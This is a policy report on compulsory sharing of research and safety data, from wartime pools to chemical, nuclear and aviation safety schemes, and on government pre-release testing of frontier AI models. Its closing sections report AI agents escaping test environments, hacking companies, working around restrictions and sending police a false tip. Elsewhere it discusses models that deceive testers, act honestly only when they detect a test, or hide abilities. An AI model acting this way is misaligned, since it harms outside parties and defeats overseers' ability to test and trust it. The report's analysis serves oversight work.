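The programme was better at producing a known rubber than at discovering new ones. In 1954 Goodrich made a synthetic version of the molecule in natural rubber, but in private research, using a type of catalyst that the chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered in Germany.

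During the Second World War, the American government also arranged for drug companies to exchange research results on penicillin. A federal laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew much better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and passed the method to the companies. The government paid for some of the factories and bought most of the early output. American production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945.

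American and British chemists also shared their research on making penicillin without mould. Hundreds of them worked on it, but the war ended before they had a usable process, and nobody fully synthesized penicillin until 1957. Pooling helped companies scale up a method that already worked, but it could not guarantee an answer to an open scientific question. A duty to share AI safety research would cover both kinds of work. The lie detector from the earlier example already works on one model and mainly needs adapting to others. Finding a training method that reliably prevents models from deceiving people may be more like the search for synthetic penicillin, an open question that sharing research might not resolve.

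### AT&T's patents

In January 1949 the government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. AT&T also owned Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor in 1947. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research and lobbied against a break-up. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts that in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents instead of splitting from Western Electric.

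A consent decree of 24 January 1956 required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. The exceptions were General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing deals with AT&T. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties for later patents. It also had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

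AT&T gave up royalties of 1 to 6 percent of its licensees' sales and received no compensation. But it kept Western Electric, which mattered far more to it. Its shares beat the rest of the Dow Jones index by about 11 percent in early 1954, when settlement talks began, so investors apparently expected a lenient settlement.

To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's old ones. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it, even if the licence is free. They compared 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, each AT&T patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison.

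Newcomers benefited most, with citations from individual inventors and small, young companies rising by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. Companies that already had licensing deals with AT&T did not cite it more often, which makes it less likely that something other than the decree caused the increase.

Innovation did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other makers, so a competitor could use the patents but had nobody to sell to. The published version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside that industry.

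In 1952, while the lawsuit was still pending, AT&T voluntarily offered licences for its transistor patents at a standard advance payment of $25,000. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended its nine-day course on how transistors work and how to make them, and Bell Labs published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) finds that citations to the transistor patents then rose by about 135 percent. Citations increased about sevenfold among companies that had sent staff to AT&T's courses and roughly doubled among the others. The attendees were probably already more interested in transistors, so the courses can't explain the whole gap. Most of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended, a much larger group, which suggests that licences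 and written instructions were enough for many inventors. Citations did not rise any further when the 1956 decree cut the royalty to zero.

### Do companies invent less after losing control?

In theory, compulsory sharing could either reduce or increase invention. The usual objection is that companies won't pay for research if rivals get the results. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) points out that compulsory licensing reduces the expected return on research, but also increases competition, which can push companies to invent more.

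After entering the First World War, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from owners in enemy countries, mostly Germany, and from 1919 licensed 727 of them to American companies. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry that had at least one licensed patent with almost 7,000 that had none. They concluded that licensing increased American invention by about 20 percent. French inventors, who could not get the licences, did not patent more in the same fields.

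The strongest effects took six to nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out much of what other firms needed to know. The German company BASF had described in detail the temperatures and pressures for making ammonia, but not the catalysts. DuPont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company bought the American patents and machinery of Bayer, another German company, but still could not work out how to make Bayer's drugs.

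In the working paper *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for 28 percent more patents in fields where the United States had licensed German inventions, relative to other fields. Some of these may have been weak patents that companies filed to block competitors, but the increase was still 17 percent for patents that their owners thought worth renewing for at least five years.

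German companies whose patents the United States had licensed increased their patenting in those fields by 91 percent compared with other German companies. That figure is uncertain because the largest companies later merged into IG Farben, and the economists had to estimate which former company each new patent belonged to. Without the years after 1924, the increase is 35 percent. The gains were largest in fields that had seen little competition, which fits the idea that new rivals pushed the established companies to invent more.

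These companies lost control of their inventions only in the United States and kept their German patents. Because they lost control through a war, they had little reason to expect the same for their next invention. Companies under a permanent duty to share would expect to lose control of their next invention too.

### Why the sewing machine pool went wrong

In 1856 the leading American sewing machine makers ended a long patent fight by combining their patents, which they licensed to other manufacturers for a fee until the pool closed in 1877. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) found that the pool appears to have discouraged patenting and innovation, particularly among its members. Patent counts can mislead, because a company in a pool may patent fewer of its inventions, so the paper also looked at how many stitches per minute the machines could sew. Speeds improved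 more slowly while the pool existed and faster after it closed.

In a later paper, *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2011) studied new companies outside the sewing machine pool and again found signs that the pool had discouraged innovation in the technology it covered. Their 2012 draft on pools in 20 industries during the New Deal of the 1930s also reported a 16 percent fall in patenting after a pool formed, according to *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012), a post on a patent law blog.

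| Inventions | Who could use them | Measured change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy-owned chemical patents | American companies that took a licence | About 20 percent more American patents | Companies chose which patents to license |
| AT&T's patents after 1956 | Almost anyone, free | 17 percent more citations | Patent examiners added some of the citations |
| Transistor patents after 1952 | Companies that bought a licence | About 135 percent more citations | No other invention of the time is really comparable |
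| Sewing machine pool | Members, and outsiders for a fee | Less patenting, slower improvement | It is a single industry |
| New Deal pools | Varied by pool | 16 percent fewer patents | The figure comes from a draft |

Who gained access probably explains the difference. Compulsory licensing let in new competitors, and the owner had to keep inventing to stay ahead of them. The sewing machine pool protected established companies from one another. A member that invented a better mechanism could expect a smaller lead over the others, while an outsider faced all the main patent owners at once. Prosecutors made much the same complaint about the car makers' shared pollution patents.

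Timing probably matters too. The inventions covered by the enemy patents and AT&T's free patents already existed, so sharing them could not discourage anyone from inventing them. The broadest sharing duty for frontier labs would amount to a permanent requirement to give competitors every future invention for free, and none of these studies measured the effects of such a requirement.

### From patents to lab secrets

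A patent publicly describes an invention and stops others from using it without permission. Compulsory licensing removes the need for permission. But with safety research, rival labs more often lack knowledge than permission, so a lab may be free to build a lie detector but not know how.

A closer comparison is a 1999 law that made the US patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) examined a million patents from before and after the change and found that later inventors began citing new patents 12 to 20 percent sooner. Earlier disclosure seems to have sped up follow-on work even though the inventors kept their rights. But these inventors had chosen to apply for patents, so they expected to reveal their inventions eventually, while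 a lab that keeps a method as a trade secret does not expect to reveal it. If a sharing duty turns out badly, the government can cancel a patent licence, but rival labs will still know any method already shared with them.

Missing know-how would be at least as big a problem for AI as it was for dyes. A lab could comply with an order to share a method by handing over a written description as unhelpful as BASF's patent. Transistor licensing suggests that governments could remedy this by making the lab teach the method and publish working instructions. It also suggests that the lab could charge a moderate fee without deterring many users.

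Labs would also have the same opportunity to delay that AT&T had. The decree made patents free only if they were published before the cut-off date. From early 1955, when AT&T could foresee the terms, its applications began taking longer to reach publication than other companies' did. A lab that expected to have to share every method it had finished by January could put off finishing its best one until February.

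In the wartime programmes, the government bought what the companies made, so a tyre company that shared its rubber recipe still had a plant to run and a customer for everything it produced. Regulators protected AT&T differently, by letting it earn a set return on its investments, and its research spending stayed steady after 1956. A frontier lab that gives away its lie detector has no guaranteed buyer or profit.

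Success would also be much harder to recognize in shared safety research. Officials could weigh the rubber and count the aircraft that earlier pools produced, and economists could count patents. If five AI labs adopt a shared detector and all report fewer lies from their models, the models may have become more honest, or they may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses.

In most of these cases, governments also wanted more invention, no matter who did it. Watzinger and colleagues count it as a benefit that AT&T's patents helped so many small newcomers. If a shared alignment method also made models more capable, a similar rush of newcomers would mean more developers with powerful AI, and some of them might have no interest in the safety work the government wanted to spread.

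## What happened when companies had to share safety data?

Companies in several industries already share what they learn about dangers, and this knowledge is more like AI safety research than patents are. Chemical companies in the European Union must share test results before they can sell their products. American nuclear operators and airlines share reports of mistakes and near-accidents, although no statute requires it. Nearly every company in these industries takes part, and safety has improved in all three, though it is hard to prove that sharing was the reason. Two American laws achieved less. Many researchers ignored a law requiring them to publish clinical trial results, and a law allowing compulsory licensing of pollution-control patents appears never to have produced a licence.

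### Europe's rules for chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The company can't sell the chemical in the EU without a registration.

Companies that register the same chemical must do so jointly. A "lead registrant" files the hazard data, and the others pay for a letter of access that lets them rely on it. The rules are strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, such as rats and fish. If one company has done such a test, another may not repeat it. The newcomer must ask for the results, and the owner must share them in return for part of the cost. For other kinds of test, the newcomer can ask for the results or repeat the test. Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use it in their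 registrations for free. The American pesticide scheme has a similar limit of 15 years.

Early practice fell short of expectations and hurt small companies most, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) set detailed rules on cost:

- The owner must list each study, its cost and the legal requirement it meets.
- A company pays only for data that it needs for its own registration.
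- If the companies can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.
- When another company joins later, the earlier ones get part of their money back.

Suppose two companies each pay €60,000 towards a €120,000 study. If a third company joins, it pays each of them €20,000, so all three have paid €40,000. Under this rule, the lab that spent 10 on a safety method in the earlier example would see its bill fall to 5 when one rival joined and to 2 when all four had. But it would get nothing for the 8 it lost in sales, because companies under REACH split only the cost of the data. This is less of a problem for chemical companies than it would be for labs, because a toxicity test doesn't explain how to make the chemical, and for many tests a rival could pay a laboratory to do its own.

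If negotiations fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA free of charge by sending in a web form and its correspondence with the other company. ECHA judges whether each side made "every effort" to agree, but it doesn't set a price. If only the newcomer made every effort, ECHA lets it use the data once it proves it has paid a share of the cost, and the owner can claim any further money in a national court.

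### How well REACH has worked

By the end of the main registration period in 2018, 13,000 companies had submitted 93,376 registrations for 22,059 chemicals, according to ECHA's *General Report 2018* (2019). ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2017) reported that companies had registered 98 percent of substances jointly. Formal disputes were rare at first. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018) counted 61 from the start of REACH to January 2017. But ECHA handled 313 in 2018, when the last deadline brought in many companies that sold small amounts of chemicals.

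The 2016 rules seem to have helped newcomers. Before then, ECHA ruled for the company seeking data or access in 13 of the 32 disputes it decided. From 2016 to January 2024, it did so in 75 of 99, although 14 of those 75 cases ended without permission to use the data because the company withdrew or never proved it had paid. In explaining its decisions in 2017 and 2018, ECHA repeatedly cited missing cost breakdowns and unexplained delays. A duty to itemise costs gave newcomers a specific ground for complaint, though they may also have learned to prepare better cases.

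Companies' most common complaints to national authorities were about unexpectedly high prices, poor communication, and the risk to confidential information and intellectual property. At least one company accused a lead registrant of withholding access to keep it out of the market. Some companies avoided sharing. In 2016 about 700 registrations still broke the joint submission rules, so ECHA wrote to the companies in 157 priority cases. It gave them six months to join the other registrants' submission or file a dispute, and threatened to revoke their registrations if they did neither.

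Joint registration doesn't guarantee good data. In 2018 ECHA checked almost 200 files on chemicals of potential concern and found important gaps in more than three-quarters of them. As of 2016, companies had never updated about 64 percent of their registrations. Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA publishes five year REACH and CLP review* notes that once registered, companies have little reason to keep paying for new studies. ECHA still listed data quality and late updates among its main problems in June 2026, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian compliance site.

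REACH has still improved knowledge of chemical hazards. A study for the Commission examined a sample of chemicals and found better data and lower estimated risks than before REACH. Registration also led to stricter classifications for more than 700 substances that may cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. These gains came from the whole system, including the duty to produce missing data, so they don't show how much sharing alone contributed. About half of the experimental studies in the database predate REACH, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), so companies had already done much of the work they shared.

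REACH is a less promising precedent for AI because labs' models differ, whereas two companies that sell the same chemical can rely on the same test. A lab can learn very little about its own model from the error rates of a rival's lie detector.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to its other customers, but it didn't. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

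Later that year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread warnings like the one that never reached Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls these reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

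INPO membership is voluntary, but refusing it would be expensive. Under federal law, all reactor owners must help pay for a serious accident at any reactor. Devanney, a writer on nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this shared liability led to INPO's creation, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's ratings also affect insurance premiums.

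The regulator's power to close a plant, and so stop it from earning money, mattered too. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the company replaced its top executives the following year.

The industry's record improved greatly. According to the CSIS presentation, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically seven times a year. About 30 years later, the typical plant produced 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

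Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO. The NRC also rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every utility joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare with. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in regulatory method. Some critics doubted that oversight had improved at all. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

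The figures can also mislead. In 1989 INPO complained to the NRC that too much attention to indicators such as unplanned shutdowns could encourage unsafe practices. An operator who knows that a shutdown will count against the plant may hesitate to order one. Similarly, if regulators judged labs by how many lies their detectors reported, a lab could improve its score by using a worse detector. Sharing also fails when nobody notices the danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

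Secrecy helped keep reports candid. INPO gave the NRC copies of some reports on condition that it didn't publish them. A public interest group sued to obtain them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret.

Utilities also had less to lose from sharing than labs would. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. And they had no reason to worry when safer plants also produced more electricity. The equivalent in AI is safety research that also makes models more capable, which would help a lab's rivals and might create new dangers.

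### Airlines and pilots

American aviation protects people who report mistakes, because a pilot who reports one could otherwise lose their licence. The reporting system began after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

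The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. It removes names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty, unless there was a crime or an accident.

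Airlines began to cooperate more closely after several crashes in 1996. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accidents and chooses the most effective countermeasures, such as better training or equipment that warns pilots of high ground. Its members adopt these measures voluntarily.

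In 2007 the FAA and the industry added a shared database, run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. It combines pilots' reports with recorder data from ordinary flights, so analysts can spot a problem before it causes a crash. By 2016, 45 airlines took part, and the database drew on operators that accounted for 99 percent of American airline operations, according to the road safety agency NHTSA (2016). The FAA can't use flight data from its approved programmes to punish an airline or its pilots, except for crimes or deliberate acts, and federal law protects voluntary safety reports from publication.

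The FAA can still put pressure on airlines that ignore the results. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors ask airlines whether they have considered the risks that the team and the database identify, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

The FAA says the fatality risk on American airlines fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. This measure counts each crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a planeload. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) reports a total of 13.9 planeloads in 65 serious accidents from 2000 to 2022. That is about 0.6 a year, so one or two crashes can change the trend a lot. In each year from 2016 to 2020, fewer than one person died for every 100 million on board, below the government's targets of about six, according to *Increase Aviation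 Safety* (2021).

Proving that sharing made flying safer is as hard as proving that it made nuclear power safer. *Safer Skies*, an article from the main pilots' union, ALPA, asks whether the credit belongs to the joint safety teams or to other efforts, such as conferences on fatigue and company culture. Aircraft and their warning systems were also improving, which would have prevented some crashes anyway. The case for sharing rests more on how it works, because analysts with records from 45 airlines can find rare problems that no single airline would meet often enough to notice.

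Safety data prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there more than 15,000 times since October 2021, and the FAA already had that data before the collision.

### Two laws that achieved less

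Companies and universities have often left disappointing clinical trials unpublished, so doctors can think a treatment works better than it does. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within 12 months of collecting the main data. The government could not enforce this requirement until a 2016 rule allowed fines, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

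DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law. Sponsors had posted results for about 64 percent of them, and on time for about 41 percent. Companies did better than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

Some researchers who missed the deadline still made their results public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials, not all of them subject to the law. Only 46 percent had results in the registry, but 81 percent had results publicly available in some form within five years. Journal articles are less useful than registry entries for comparing trials, because authors choose what to include.

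The law probably did some good even with weak enforcement. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that British universities had left about 90 percent of their overdue trials without results on the same registry by October 2020. The American law covered only four of these trials. The comparison is rough, since the universities may have published results elsewhere. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, called for regular audits and for holding individuals accountable for missing results.

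Under Section 308 of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, a federal court can order a patent owner to license a patent on reasonable terms if another company needs it to meet certain pollution standards. No court appears to have done so. The threat of an order may have helped some companies negotiate a licence privately, but that would be hard to detect.

The conditions for a compulsory licence are demanding. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must apply to the attorney general, who must find that the patent is not reasonably available, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the lack of a licence may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. J. J. Keller (2022), a compliance publisher, reports that EPA rules from 1994 limit each application to one patent and require the company to have tried to get a licence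 first. Car makers, an obvious group of users, already had free access to the pollution patents they had pooled. Section 308 covers only patents, so it would not help a company that needed unpublished know-how.

### Which features went with success?

| | Common format | Who pays | Protection for those who share | Intermediary | Risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Yes | Users split the cost | Others must pay to use the data | ECHA | Loss of the right to sell |
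| INPO | Yes | Member utilities | Confidential reports | INPO | Trouble with insurance and the NRC |
| Aviation | Yes | The FAA and airlines | No punishment for most honest mistakes | NASA and MITRE | Closer inspection |
| Clinical trials | Yes | Each sponsor | Little | A public registry | Very little until recently |
| Section 308 | No | The licensee | A reasonable royalty | A court | A court order, in theory |

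The clinical trials law had a common format, which makes shared data much easier to use, and a well-run registry. Its main weakness was enforcement. A university that missed its deadline usually lost nothing, while chemical companies could lose their market and nuclear plants could lose their insurance. The five cases differ too much to settle the matter, but consequences seem to matter more than whether the duty is formally compulsory. For example, every nuclear utility is a member of INPO, although membership is voluntary.

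Protection from punishment matters most when a report exposes the reporter's own mistake. Pilots needed it to report their own errors, but a chemical company that shares a toxicity study is not admitting a mistake. Like a pilot, a lab whose model lied to a customer would be reporting its own failure, and it may not do so if the report could be used in a lawsuit. The lab needs no immunity to share its tool for detecting when models lie, but it would want to be paid.

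A trusted intermediary helped most where companies feared the regulator or one another. NASA and MITRE could collect reports that pilots and airlines would have hesitated to give the FAA directly. ECHA could settle disputes between competitors because it sold no chemicals. Cost sharing mattered most under REACH, where rivals used studies that one of them had paid for. Airlines and utilities mostly exchanged warnings, which cost little to share and lost the company sharing them few customers. Labs would often be sharing methods that are expensive to develop and help sell their models, so they would have stronger reasons to hold back than any of these industries did.

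## How does government testing of risky models work?

American and British officials test some frontier models before release, usually by connecting to computers that the lab controls. No law in either country requires labs to take part. In June 2026 President Trump gave the leading American role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. His administration finished the detailed rules in August but has kept them secret, so outsiders know more about the general method of testing than about current American practice.

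### From request to result

Suppose the lab whose model lies to its testers plans to release it in two months, and a government agency wants to examine it first. The two sides first agree on which version the testers will use, what they may do with it, and who may see the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for any public account of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More companies signed up in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect when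 a model came out.

The form of access largely determines what the testers can find out.

| Access | What testers could learn about the lying model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remote connection to the finished product | How often a customer would meet a lie | Little more than in ordinary use |
| Remote connection to a version without safeguards | What the model can do when it never refuses | An intruder on the connection gets an unprotected model |
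| Internal activity, or permission to retrain the model | Whether the lie detector works, and whether retraining brings out hidden behaviour | Testers learn how the lab builds its models |
| A copy of the weights | All of this, without the lab watching | A thief could run the model indefinitely |

Testers want a version without safeguards because labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. If the finished product refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, testers still don't know whether it could have. An attacker who tricks the model, or steals its weights and removes the refusals, could get whatever help it is able to give. Testers therefore measure what the unprotected model can do first, then test how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given both protected and unprotected versions to CAISI and its British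 counterpart, UK AISI.

Much of the testing is automated. Software gives the model thousands of questions or tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and records what the model does. Specialists also probe the model by hand, because an experienced hacker can recognise a useful partial answer that a scoring program would mark as a failure.

Rare failures take the most time to find.

**Illustration (invented figures).** The model secretly breaks a rule in one task out of 10,000.

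- To have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, testers must run about 30,000 tasks.
- If each task takes an hour and the testers have 30 days, they must keep about 42 tasks running at once, day and night.
- If they have only a week, they must run about 179 at once.

More computing power can make up for a short deadline in automated tests, but it helps specialists much less, because they need time to read what the model did and think of something else to try.

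The lab normally sees the findings first, so that it can fix problems or dispute mistakes, and the public may later get a summary. In late 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A similar report on the lying model could give customers an independent figure to compare with the lab's own.

### Three places to run the model

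Testing at the lab is the cheapest option because the lab already has the computers, its engineers can help when something breaks, and the weights stay where they are. It also suits the lying model best, because the lab has already built the tools that the lie detector needs. But the lab may be able to see the questions, and could then train the model to pass. Officials also can't type classified questions into an ordinary company computer.

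Testing on isolated government computers keeps the questions secret, but the agency then needs its own copy of the weights and enough hardware to run it. A model with 2 trillion weights, a plausible size although labs rarely publish theirs, fills 2 terabytes of memory at one byte per weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes, so the agency needs two such servers, at several hundred thousand dollars each, to run one copy. Two might be enough for the 42 simultaneous tasks in the illustration. Retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities can take several times as much memory.

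A second copy of the weights also gives thieves another opportunity to steal them. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Without the lab's engineers, government testers may also set the model up badly and conclude that it is less capable than it is.

The Energy Department's national laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have supercomputers and scientists who design nuclear weapons. These scientists are nearly indispensable for testing what a model knows about such weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Most AI company employees lack the clearance to write realistic questions about it or to learn whether the model's answers are right.

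The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a classified setting in April 2024. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, written for engineers without access to classified information. This is a sensible way to share classified results because the lab can learn what to block without being told the secret reasons for blocking it.

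National laboratories can also store model weights. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The model was for scientific research, so the agreement is evidence only that a frontier lab will put a model on a government machine when it trusts the security and wants the government as a customer.

| Place | Security | Computing cost | Depth |
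|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | The weights stay put, but the lab may see the questions | Low | Potentially the greatest, if the lab cooperates |
| Isolated government computers | The questions stay secret, but there is another copy of the weights to guard | High, because the agency must buy or rent hardware | Depends on the hardware and the testers' skill with an unfamiliar model |
| A national laboratory | Strict vetting and physical security, with the same worry about copies | High, though some of the machines already exist and have other work to do | Greatest for nuclear questions, with no special advantage for deception |

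A law that sent every risky model to one kind of site would therefore get some tests wrong.

### Why testers isolate models

Besides guarding the weights against theft, testers have to protect outsiders from the model itself. Several labs failed to do this in their own tests in 2026.

OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that within days Meta became the third large lab to disclose such a breach. The Information, a technology news site, had identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1.

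In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Detecting and reporting this took two months. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

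These incidents are a good reason to isolate models during testing. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to encourage it to hack, and it may attack a real company if its network connects to the internet. The incidents are a weaker reason to require testing at government sites, since any lab can disconnect a test network, as Anthropic did. A secure facility would help more where a lab is careless or slow to notice problems. For example, the Philadelphia tip could not have left a disconnected building, even if nobody was monitoring the test.

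Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Customers will want the model to use the web, but testers can only offer it imitation websites, which the model may recognize as fake. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. If the lying model behaves honestly whenever it detects signs of a test, an obviously artificial setting will make it look safer than it is. Testers could reduce this problem by replaying records of real work inside the isolated network, if customers agreed.

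### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with one danger, advanced hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to develop classified tests and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

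The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose those partners. The public release may come well after the partners get access. The terms must protect the lab's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against misuse by insiders.

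A draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. With 90 days, the testers in the earlier illustration would have needed to run only 14 tasks at once.

This process would miss the lying model unless it was also skilled at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from safety, such as whether models share human values, to security against attacks. Deception could still affect the hacking tests, because a model that hides its abilities might score below the threshold.

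According to Breaking Defense (2026), labs can decline to provide access to their models but cannot opt out of the NSA's designation. But the NSA would struggle to assess an unreleased model that the lab won't let it use, so a refusal could delay the designation until the model is on sale.

The order specifies no penalties, but the government can pressure labs in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute, apparently the same episode. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Having seen this happen to a competitor, other labs may not feel entirely free to refuse a request.

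The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing or approval process. Defense One describes the order as prohibiting such a process, which goes further than the text. Congress remains free to create one, and the order does not rule out a president using some other power to do so.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration met its 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. Three sources told Axios that it would give the details only to companies that took part (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

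Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group's page on the case, argues that officials are choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release products. That is probably too strong for the framework as the order describes it, because officials need little authority to accept access that a lab offers them. The complaint would be fair if labs could not realistically refuse.

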